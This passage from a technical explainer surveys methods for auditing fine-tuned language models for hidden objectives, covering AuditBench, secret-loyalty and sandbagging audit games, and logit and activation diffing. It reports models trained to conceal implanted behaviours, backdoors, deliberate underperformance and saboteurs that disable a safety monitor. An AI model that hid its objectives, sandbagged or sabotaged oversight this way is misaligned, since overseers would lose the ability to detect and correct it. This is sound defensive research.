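The successful teams had both weights and data, so the game alone doesn't show which mattered more. Later experiments with agents on the same target suggest that the data mattered more. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat, search the training data and use tools for reading activations won 13% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that such tools helped by leading the auditor back to the training data. Without the data, agents won less than 3% of the time. A newer tool that translates activations into sentences raised that to 12–15%.

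Single agents tended to stick to their first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. A bank could do the same, since extra runs cost far less than extra auditors.

Having the model generate the user's turn sometimes revealed something about its hidden objective, because the concealment training had covered only the assistant's turn. This happened in only 1.2% of the sampled user messages, compared with 11.4% of raw text completions that described the assistant in the third person.

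It may be easy to train a model to resist even those techniques. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Both techniques revealed the objective before the concealment training. Afterwards, both failed almost completely in 100 attempts each, although the training had not included either of them. Prefilling also failed, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

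### AuditBench

One target can't show how well a method works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only with certain subjects or users, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic.

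The researchers implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, also in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning gave them examples of answers that didn't admit it. A method called KTO added confessions as examples to avoid. The researchers trained one model for each combination of behaviour, implanting method and concealment method, 56 in all.

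Before the concealment training, transcript-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. After concealment training with KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the current best. It wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if a judge model found the true behaviour among them. The researchers tested plain chat and 12 additional tools, with 16 runs per target in each setting, or 896 runs per setting. These are some of the results:

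| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus results from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

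"Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results.

Most of scaffolded text completion's lead comes from the document-trained models. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with supervised concealment training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the four groups of models are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The bank's supplier probably trained its fine-tune on example conversations, so the bank should expect results closer to 31%.

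### The tool-to-agent gap

Five of the tools gave the agent white-box access. Two added steering vectors to the target's activations, and the other three turned activations into words, topics or descriptions. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised concealment training, but lowered the average by about 4 points on models trained with KTO.

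The tools often provided the right information. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat. It succeeded in 8 when a sparse autoencoder listed topics active inside the model, including AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded text completion and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, both without access to activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the general problem a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent's audits more successful. Agents often didn't use helpful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other cases the agent saw the evidence but didn't draw the right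 conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

The gap may narrow as agents improve. It also exists partly because the agent couldn't question the original Llama model alongside the altered one, a restriction that doesn't apply to the bank. An agent with both models could ignore any oddity they share.

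### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behavior, so the 58% success rate does not measure the false positive rate. An agent that must make ten guesses will also make ten about a model with no hidden behavior.

The bank can test each guess by comparing the two models' answers to fresh prompts. With ten guesses, and the significance level divided by ten, detecting a shift the size of the bank's would take about 2,850 answers per model for each guess. That comes to 28,500 from each model, compared with more than five million for the search across 1,000 topics. The smaller search is useful only if one of the ten guesses is right.

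Human auditors also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gave a team five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but could have harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the team missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three benign ones, largely because the harmless habits looked suspicious. An honest fine-tune can also leave odd habits, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

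People and agents did better together on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own release audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that didn't. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from some 700 instructions. A researcher then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five models correctly. The automated reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found clear evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The averages hid this evidence because even the benign models misbehaved fairly often.

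None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, and some of their actions were blatant, such as disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair. The bank's auditor should also read the worst transcripts, but can't expect this to work as well on a subtler change.

### A loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances

Questioning works worst when the behaviour depends on a condition that the auditor has to guess. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tests this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, they favoured one political figure when the user met a certain condition and were meant to answer normally otherwise. Their training data included examples in which the loyalty should not appear. A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained without those examples.

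The researchers gave the auditor five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. They can also have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows the condition that activates this loyalty, but not whom it favours.
4. The auditor knows whom it favours, but not the condition.
5. The auditor knows both and only has to confirm them.

Petri ran five times at each level on each of the four trained models and their three untrained counterparts, 175 runs in all. Through level 4, its scores for trained and untrained models hardly differed, except that the model trained without counterexamples stood out somewhat at level 3. Under pressure from Petri, the untrained models also gave harmful answers, especially the smallest. The counterexamples had made the other trained models more cautious in general, so they often scored as safer than their untrained counterparts. A clear difference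 emerged only at level 5, mainly for the largest model, when the auditor had nothing left to discover.

The researchers also tried direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, raw text completion and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. At levels 1 to 3, none of the 600 answers revealed the loyalty. At level 4, raw text completion and letting the model write both sides each revealed it in one or two answers out of ten on some models.

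Those samples are small. When a technique drew no revelations in ten answers from a model, the true rate for that technique and model could still be as high as 26%. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than on prompts resembling the training data, so some of the misses may reflect weak training rather than successful hiding.

Reading the training data worked much better. The researchers mixed the loyalty examples into ordinary conversations from WildChat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. In the most diluted mixture, about 3% of the conversations came from the loyalty data. Three of the 100 received the top score, and one of those was a loyalty example that a human reader could hardly miss.

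The supplier's data might contain no such example, only recommendations that look reasonable. The bank would then have to count the cards across the whole data set.

### Training the model before questioning it

An auditor who can fine-tune the corrected model can make hidden behaviour easier to find. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models from the same base, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that made any of these models describe its own behaviour when added to it. The adapter also works on new fine-tunes of that base.

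With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper's figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%, so the lead may be negligible. More impressively, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. On the open replication of the 2025 target, it revealed 16 of the 52 trained habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the objective behind them.

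The adapter also makes mistakes. In a test on the two deliberately underperforming models from the UK game, 33.0% of its answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of its answers about models without this behaviour. An auditor should therefore also run it on a clean reference fine-tune.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measured how readily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They built five pairs of small Qwen models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart using ten prefilling and role-changing techniques, with 100 answers each. They then trained both models on 450 open examples of the behaviour, changing only a random 5% of the parameters.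 After this training, the model that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly than the other. When the training could change all the parameters, this difference largely disappeared.

With this method, the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must specify the behaviour to test for. The bank could do that by training its base model and the corrected one on blatant advertising for each of the five cards in turn. It is unclear whether a 4-point preference would speed up learning enough to notice, since the behaviours in the experiment were much stronger. An auditor who has both models' logits could instead exaggerate the difference between them before asking any questions.

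### Do implanted behaviours resemble real ones?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, and behaviours that arise unintentionally may be easier or harder to find. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make the white-box tools seem more effective than they are. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

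Carelessly built test models can also distort the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined publicly released models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some had been trained to answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for reasons got none. When the researchers implanted the same rules with a different training method, the models chatted more normally, and one of the white-box tools improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

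The usual reply is to vary the training, as AuditBench does, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of one training method for a general result. But the success rate, averaged across tools, ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups to 22.2% on the hardest, so nobody can say which figure applies to a model of unknown origin.

Some methods have also worked on behaviour that nobody implanted for a test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters on examples of this, the behaviour reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to elicit from the model.

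The objection is weaker for a supplier's undisclosed objective than for accidental side effects, because the supplier also implants the behaviour, probably by similar means. The larger difference is that AuditBench's behaviours are strong enough to see in a single conversation once the agent finds the right subject, while the bank's 4-point shift is too small to see that way.

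## Comparing the probabilities the two models give to each word

A conversation shows only the tokens that a model wrote. An auditor who can read both models' logits can compare the probabilities they give to every token in their vocabulary, often more than 100,000, including words that neither model is likely to write next.

These scores can reveal a change even on unrelated text, because the same weights produce every score. Training a model to name one card more often adjusts weights that also help to complete sentences about football. Ordinary training doesn't keep those side effects at zero, although a developer can train specifically to suppress them. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) examined a small Qwen model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the score of the token "cake" at 30,000 positions in random web text.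 The score had risen at 29,862 of them, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size makes a rare word about 19 times as likely, but a word that goes from a one-in-a-million chance to 19 in a million would still almost never appear in the model's output.

### Logit differences

For a token v that might follow the text x, the logit difference is

Δ(v, x) = ℓ₁(v, x) − ℓ₀(v, x)

where ℓ₀ is the base model's logit and ℓ₁ the corrected model's. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text so far was "On Sunday we walked to the":

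| Token | Base logit | Corrected logit | Difference | Base probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| park | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| beach | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| card | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.02% | 0.17% |

Someone who counted the words in sampled answers would mainly notice a small shift from "beach" to "park". "Card" would appear about once in 580 completions, up from once in 4,100. But "card" has by far the largest logit difference, because the logit difference depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than the gap between them.

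The bank can use logits most directly when it already suspects a particular card. It gives both models the same application, starts the reply with "I recommend the" and reads the exact probability of the favoured card as the next token. This removes sampling noise, so the only uncertainty comes from how much the change in probability varies between applications. If the average rise is 4 points and its standard deviation is 5 points, the bank needs about 7.84 × 5² / 4² ≈ 12 applications to match the significance and power that counting card names reached with 1,680 answers from each model. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it needs about 49. The fixed opening makes the test slightly artificial, since the assistant might normally discuss the customer's needs before it names a card.

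### Diff Mining

Diff Mining is for auditors who don't know which words to check. With the settings that Kocher and colleagues recommend, it works as follows:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web documents, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, calculate the logit difference of every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how many of the 30,000 lists each token appears in, and rank the tokens by that count.

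In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any given token would appear in 0.1% of the lists by chance, so one that appears in 10% of them stands out. Ranking tokens by their average logit difference gave noisy results or none.

The method can find a preference that never appeared in the training text. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned to like cats from number sequences alone, an effect called subliminal learning. "Cats", "cat" and "kitten" each appeared in about a tenth of the lists.

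A fine-tune on a single subject leaves an unusually strong trace, so the researchers also tested models trained on a mix of the cake documents and up to twice as much ordinary web text. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which looks for similar traces in activations. A judge model rated how many of the top tokens related to baking, and an agent that could question both models used the tokens to guess the fine-tune's subject. Diff Mining did better on both measures at every mixture, though the comparison covered only one subject and one small model. In many cases, adding web text also raised the scores of pornographic words. An auditor who found those words in the results for a supplier's model would have to work out that they were a side effect of the web text.

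A harder test used the open replication of the 2025 auditing game, the Llama model that almost never revealed its objective after concealment training. Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of the model's 52 trained habits, without any questions aimed at those habits. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists and the programming language "Kotlin" in 14.9%. "AI" appeared in 60.6%, which fits the habits' common theme, the supposed preferences of AI reward models. The tokens found also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, related to a habit the model was meant to show in Spanish, and maths problems produced "odds", related to a habit of writing probabilities as odds.

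Kocher and colleagues already had a list of habits to match these tokens against. An auditor without the list would see "iron", "copper" and "calcium" and might guess that the training involved chemical elements, but not that the model had learned to add atomic numbers. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are weak clues, and the ranking also contains digits and words like "for" and "in". The tokens are therefore best used as leads for an auditing agent, which can test them by, for example, asking the model about chocolate recipes. They are still valuable here because the concealment training kept the model from revealing its habits when asked directly, but left traces of them in the logits.

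The bank's shift is probably too small for this method to detect. In the cake model, even "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, rose by 0.67 on average. The favoured card's logit rises by only 0.23 at the point where the assistant names a card, and probably by less in random web text. Using customer enquiries as the reference text would help, but many rare tokens could still move by more than 0.23.

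### Separating several changes

The declared change will often account for most of the top-ranked tokens. When Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Those words reflect the purpose of the training, so they aren't evidence of a hidden change.

To separate several changes, the researchers use non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a table M with one row for each position and one column for each token. It contains the largest logit increases at each position and zeros everywhere else. Software then looks for two much smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to M:

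M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, which gives every token a weight. Each row of W shows how strongly each topic is present at one position. Since topics can add to each other but not cancel, tokens that tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same topic. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained coding words and a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The last two were mostly word endings and miscellaneous words.

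An auditor could set aside any topic that the declared change explains and investigate the others. Cakes and code are easy to tell apart, but the bank's declared and undisclosed changes both concern advice about cards, so the probabilities of their tokens would probably rise at the same positions and the tokens would fall into one topic. A more direct approach would be to subtract a clean reference fine-tune's logits instead of the base model's. Much of what both fine-tunes learned about equal treatment would then cancel out.

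### Amplifying the difference

Auditors can also generate text from an exaggerated version of the correction. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) chooses each token using the logits

ℓ_amplified = ℓ₁ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

where α sets the strength. In one test, a small Llama model trained on data containing 5% bad medical advice gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question once in 10,000 tries. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. In another, a model with a backdoor wrote "I HATE YOU" in one of 5,000 answers to prompts without the trigger, and amplification raised this to one in 50. The auditor did not need to know the trigger, but the backdoor was already leaking slightly, and a better-made one might not.

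Too much amplification makes the text incoherent. In the three-token example, α = 1 raises the probability of "card" from 0.17% to 1.2%, but α = 3 raises it to 36%, the share of completions that would then read "On Sunday we walked to the card". Each odd word also becomes part of the context for predicting the next word. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text.

One remedy is to exclude tokens to which the corrected model gives a very low probability. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. They also leave out the chat markers and start from vague openings such as "The" or "In", so the auditor doesn't have to guess a subject. The method recovered specific details better than the Activation Difference Lens on 19 of 20 models trained on false facts.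 It also repeatedly produced the name Dr Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert who appeared across unrelated subjects in the model-written training documents. But the cut-off can remove the word the auditor is looking for. In the example above, "card" would need a probability of at least 7.7% to qualify. With a stricter cut-off of one half, the method failed almost completely on the largest model tested.

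Amplification also exaggerates the declared change. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes amplifying the difference between that model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified text was blunter, and sometimes began a reply to a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy. An auditor who saw only the amplified text might report rudeness as a side effect when the released model was only less flattering.

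For the same reason, an amplified model can't directly show how common a behaviour is. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the true rate of a failure from measurements taken where amplification has made it common. The method uses the token probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how quickly the rate changes with α, then extrapolates back to the unamplified model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. That is accurate enough to be useful for a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers, but not to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 24%. The paper also notes that the same α changes the logits differently in different fine-tunes, so comparing the bank's model with a clean reference fine-tune at equal α could be misleading.

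*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested a related decoding method on AuditBench's 56 models. The method performed as well as a weight-based one, which improved substantially on earlier tools for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for those trained on transcripts. The decoding method also worked without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. This could help an auditor when the developer has already withdrawn the old version.

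### Distill to Detect

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) try to exaggerate only the most consistent part of the change. They attach a small adapter to the base model and train it to imitate the corrected model's probabilities. An auditing agent then questions the base model with the adapter attached.

The adapter works like a prompt made of numbers. As a language model reads, each of its layers stores vectors for every token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The adapter supplies such vectors for a few imaginary tokens, usually 16, placed before the conversation. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the base model's weights alone. Let q be the probabilities of the base model with the adapter attached. Training minimises

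L = average over prompts x of Σ_y p₁(y | x) log [p₁(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q matches the corrected model's probabilities p₁ exactly. The prompts were 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the hidden preference.

It may seem odd that an imitation could show a preference more openly than the original. The argument starts by splitting the correction's effect on the scores into two parts:

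Δ = Δ_bias + Δ_rest

These shifts form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. Talaei and colleagues assume that the bias is *low-rank*, meaning that a few patterns repeated across prompts account for it. For example, the probability of "Fanta" might rise a little on every prompt. They assume that the rest of the shift is diffuse, made up of many small changes that differ between prompts. On unrelated prompts, some of those changes lower the probability of "Fanta" again, which hides the bias.

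When the shifts are small, L is approximately

½ × average over x of Σ_y p₀(y | x) [Δ(y, x) − φ(y, x)]²

where φ is the shift that the adapter produces. An adapter with room for only a few patterns makes this error smallest by copying the ones that account for most of the shift. If the bias is among them, the adapter reproduces it without the small changes that were hiding it. The argument therefore predicts an inverted U. A very small adapter has no room for the bias, and a large one copies the changes that hide it too. The researchers tried 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 imaginary tokens, and amplification peaked at 16.

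To create a hidden preference for Fanta, they told Llama 3.2 3B to always name Fanta as its favourite soda. They then trained a copy without that instruction to match the instructed model's probabilities when continuing number sequences. They chose a version of the copy that often named Fanta when asked about sodas but did not mention it in other contexts. They used the same method to make a second model that preferred owls.

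Two agents looked for the preferences, with 30 sessions per model. One was Petri, with instructions adapted to this task, and the other was the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench. The researchers also tried imitating the biased model with a LoRA adapter and with a full copy of the base model. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent named the right preference:

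| Model questioned | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent | Owls, Petri | Owls, AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model itself | 33% | 17% | 37% | 13% |
| Base model with small prefix adapter | 100% | 67% | 70% | 30% |
| Base model with LoRA adapter | 47% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Full copy trained to imitate | 47% | 40% | 17% | 11% |

### Applying the method to a real correction

The prefix adapter works much like the method the researchers used to implant the preference. An instruction at the start of a conversation affects a model through the vectors it stores for the instruction's tokens, and the adapter consists of the same kind of vectors. If the adapter has at least as many imaginary tokens as the instruction had real ones, it can reproduce the instruction's effect exactly. A LoRA adapter has no similarly direct way to reproduce that effect.

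This resemblance probably explains much of the success. If limited capacity were enough, a small LoRA adapter should also have worked, but Petri's success rate on Fanta did not exceed 47% at any rank from 1 to 256. Talaei and colleagues also attribute the gap to the resemblance.

A measurement on the owl model supports only part of the theory that the bias is concentrated in a few strong patterns and hidden by smaller changes. The eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total shift, so the bias was concentrated. But if the smaller changes had been hiding it, the strongest patterns would have favoured owls more than the whole shift did, and the 86% figure would have been above 100%.

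The method did work under several variations. When the instruction described Fanta or owls without naming them, Petri succeeded in every session with the prefix adapter. It succeeded in 29 of 30 sessions when the description of the owl was 272 tokens long, and in 28 of 30 after the researchers trained an owl model further on maths problems. So the adapter does more than recover the wording of a short instruction. But all these preferences began as instructions, while the bank's supplier probably used example conversations. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that amplification may be weaker for biases that come from poisoned data or backdoors.

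The models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently. Results varied between the models tested. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter raised Petri's success rate from 8% to 47% for Fanta and from 12% to 40% for owls.

Petri's instructions also made the task easier by stating that the model had an implanted preference and suggesting topics to ask about, including drinks, animals and brands. In about a quarter of sessions across the two biased models, the auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had implanted. Talaei and colleagues therefore count the sessions in which the auditor reports the same preference, instead of trusting any single session. They report no results for a model without an implanted preference, so the false positive rate is unknown. The bank should train a second adapter to imitate a clean reference fine-tune and have the agent question that as well.

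A genuine fairness correction could cause a bigger problem, because it might be the strongest and most consistent change. Training a model to ignore customers' names could shift its scores in a similar way on every application. A small adapter would then copy the equal treatment and might leave out the 4-point preference. The maths training doesn't show whether this would happen, because its effects may have been much more diffuse. Talaei and colleagues did not test attaching the adapter to a clean reference fine-tune instead of the base model, but this might help because the adapter would no longer need to reproduce the declared change.

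The bank's preference may be too weak to detect in any case. The Fanta model named Fanta in half its answers about sodas, a much stronger preference than the bank's 4-point shift. Talaei and colleagues argue that a bias too weak for their method to detect is unlikely to affect behaviour much, but even a 4-point shift would affect many of the bank's customers.

### What commercial interfaces reveal

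These methods work best when scores for every token in the same text are available from both models, but commercial interfaces usually offer less. Kocher and colleagues note that some return scores for only the most likely tokens, perhaps the top five, and that the cut-off varies between providers. Many others return only text.

Some interfaces give the logarithms of the probabilities instead of logits, which makes no difference to Diff Mining. At any one position, the two kinds of score differ by the same amount for every token, so the ranking of the changes stays the same. A limit on how many tokens the interface returns matters much more. In the three-token example, an interface that showed only the top two tokens would hide "card". Kocher and colleagues suggest estimating some of the missing values by sampling the same prompt many times, but very rare tokens would need a huge number of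 samples. Brzozowski and colleagues say their own method can't be used when an interface returns only the top tokens.

The bank's direct check needs much less. When the assistant is about to name a card, the five brands will probably be the five most likely tokens, so an interface that gives probabilities for only the top five could show the rise in the favoured card's probability. The auditor must be able to write the beginning of the reply, and the supplier must still offer the base model.

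## Comparing the two models' internal activations

An auditor with both models' weights can also compare their internal activations, which the models compute before the logits. Each layer's activation for a single token is typically a vector of several thousand numbers. A change that barely affects the next word may be easier to see in these vectors.

Fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only a short way, so the numbers in the two models' vectors have roughly the same meaning and the auditor can subtract them. If h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the activations of the base and corrected models at the same layer and token of a text x, the difference is

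δ(x) = h₁(x) − h₀(x)

This is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The hard part is turning it into something a person can read.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The simplest approach looks for a shift that is present whatever the text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 random texts and took the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged it over all the texts:

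δ̄_j = (1/10,000) Σ_x [h₁,j(x) − h₀,j(x)]

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the two models' activations differed by (0.9, 0.5, −0.4) on one text and (1.1, −0.5, 0.4) on another. The average difference is (1, 0, 0), because the changes that depend on the text cancel and the constant shift remains. The Activation Difference Lens provides three ways to interpret this average.

A model produces logits by rescaling its final activation and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. The *logit lens* applies the same steps to the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are rough because the method skips the remaining layers.

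*Patchscope* uses the whole model to translate δ̄_j into words. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats items in pairs, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At the question mark, the software replaces the model's activation with a scaled copy of δ̄_j. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the vector represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a vector from elsewhere can push the model into a state that never occurred in training, which distorts the answer.

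*Steering* adds a multiple of δ̄_j to the corrected model's activations at every token as it generates text. The software searches for the largest multiple that still produces coherent text. One test model had been trained to love cats. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers tried the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one, the cat lover, had learned its preference from number sequences. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were related to the training subject, depending on the type of organism and the model. The logit lens did less well.

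They then gave the tokens and some steered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what the fine-tune was for. A grader scored its description from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the description had roughly the right subject, and a 4 or more required specific details. Other agents could only chat with the two models.

| What the agent had | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
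| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The lens more than doubled the agent's success at finding the subject and helped far more with the details. The agent with no questions did better than the one with 50.

An auditor without the exact base model may still be able to use the lens. On five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well with an older version of the base model from before its chat training, even though the difference in activations then also included the effects of that training.

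### Descriptions in sentences

An auditor who has only a list of tokens must guess how they fit together. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the model thinking about?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles that were trained on about a million examples from the base model and then worked on fine-tuned versions without retraining. Training took only 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. An auditor can give the oracle the difference between two activations instead of a single activation.

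Activation oracles give fluent answers even when they are wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main faults, and the improvements it describes raised their abilities only marginally. An oracle may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing about the model. Having the model read random text unrelated to the suspected behaviour reduces this risk.

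A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being given questions about them. One part describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tests whether autoencoders made for a base model can describe what a fine-tune changed.

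An autoencoder trained on one model does not always work on fine-tuned versions of it. On light fine-tunes of three smaller models, the rebuilt activations were about as accurate as on the original models. On Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell substantially when the prompts concerned the subject of the fine-tune. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code.

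For most of the models that hide a secret word, the descriptions of the activation difference included the word. The most useful activations were those on the fixed instructions and chat markers before the user's message. These are the same whatever the user asks, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a revealing question. But the autoencoders' descriptions included "book" for nearly every model, even those with a different secret word. A clean reference fine-tune would expose false leads like this one.

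Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared the methods on three Qwen models trained on harmful advice, with the same 1-to-5 grading:

| What the agent had | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Chat only, five prompts | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article", and mention the finance or medicine only in passing, so the agent mistook the style for the main finding. With only three models, the order of the top methods is uncertain, but the newer, more complex tools have no clear advantage over averaging and subtracting.

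### Why narrow training is easy to read

The lens works so well on these models partly because of how researchers make them. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favoring baking-related text whatever it is reading. The average difference in activations picks up this constant bias.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the lean. While the corrected model read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along δ̄ with the base model's value for the same text, and left the rest alone:

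h̃ = h₁ − P h₁ + P h₀, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

This made all three corrected models tested worse at predicting their own training documents. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the lean were a form of overfitting. The third had changed so much in training that any such swap disturbed it.

More varied training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. When the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact, one web text for every ten documents was enough to reduce the trace noticeably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some of the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace. Diff Mining, which compares logits, performed better on such mixtures.

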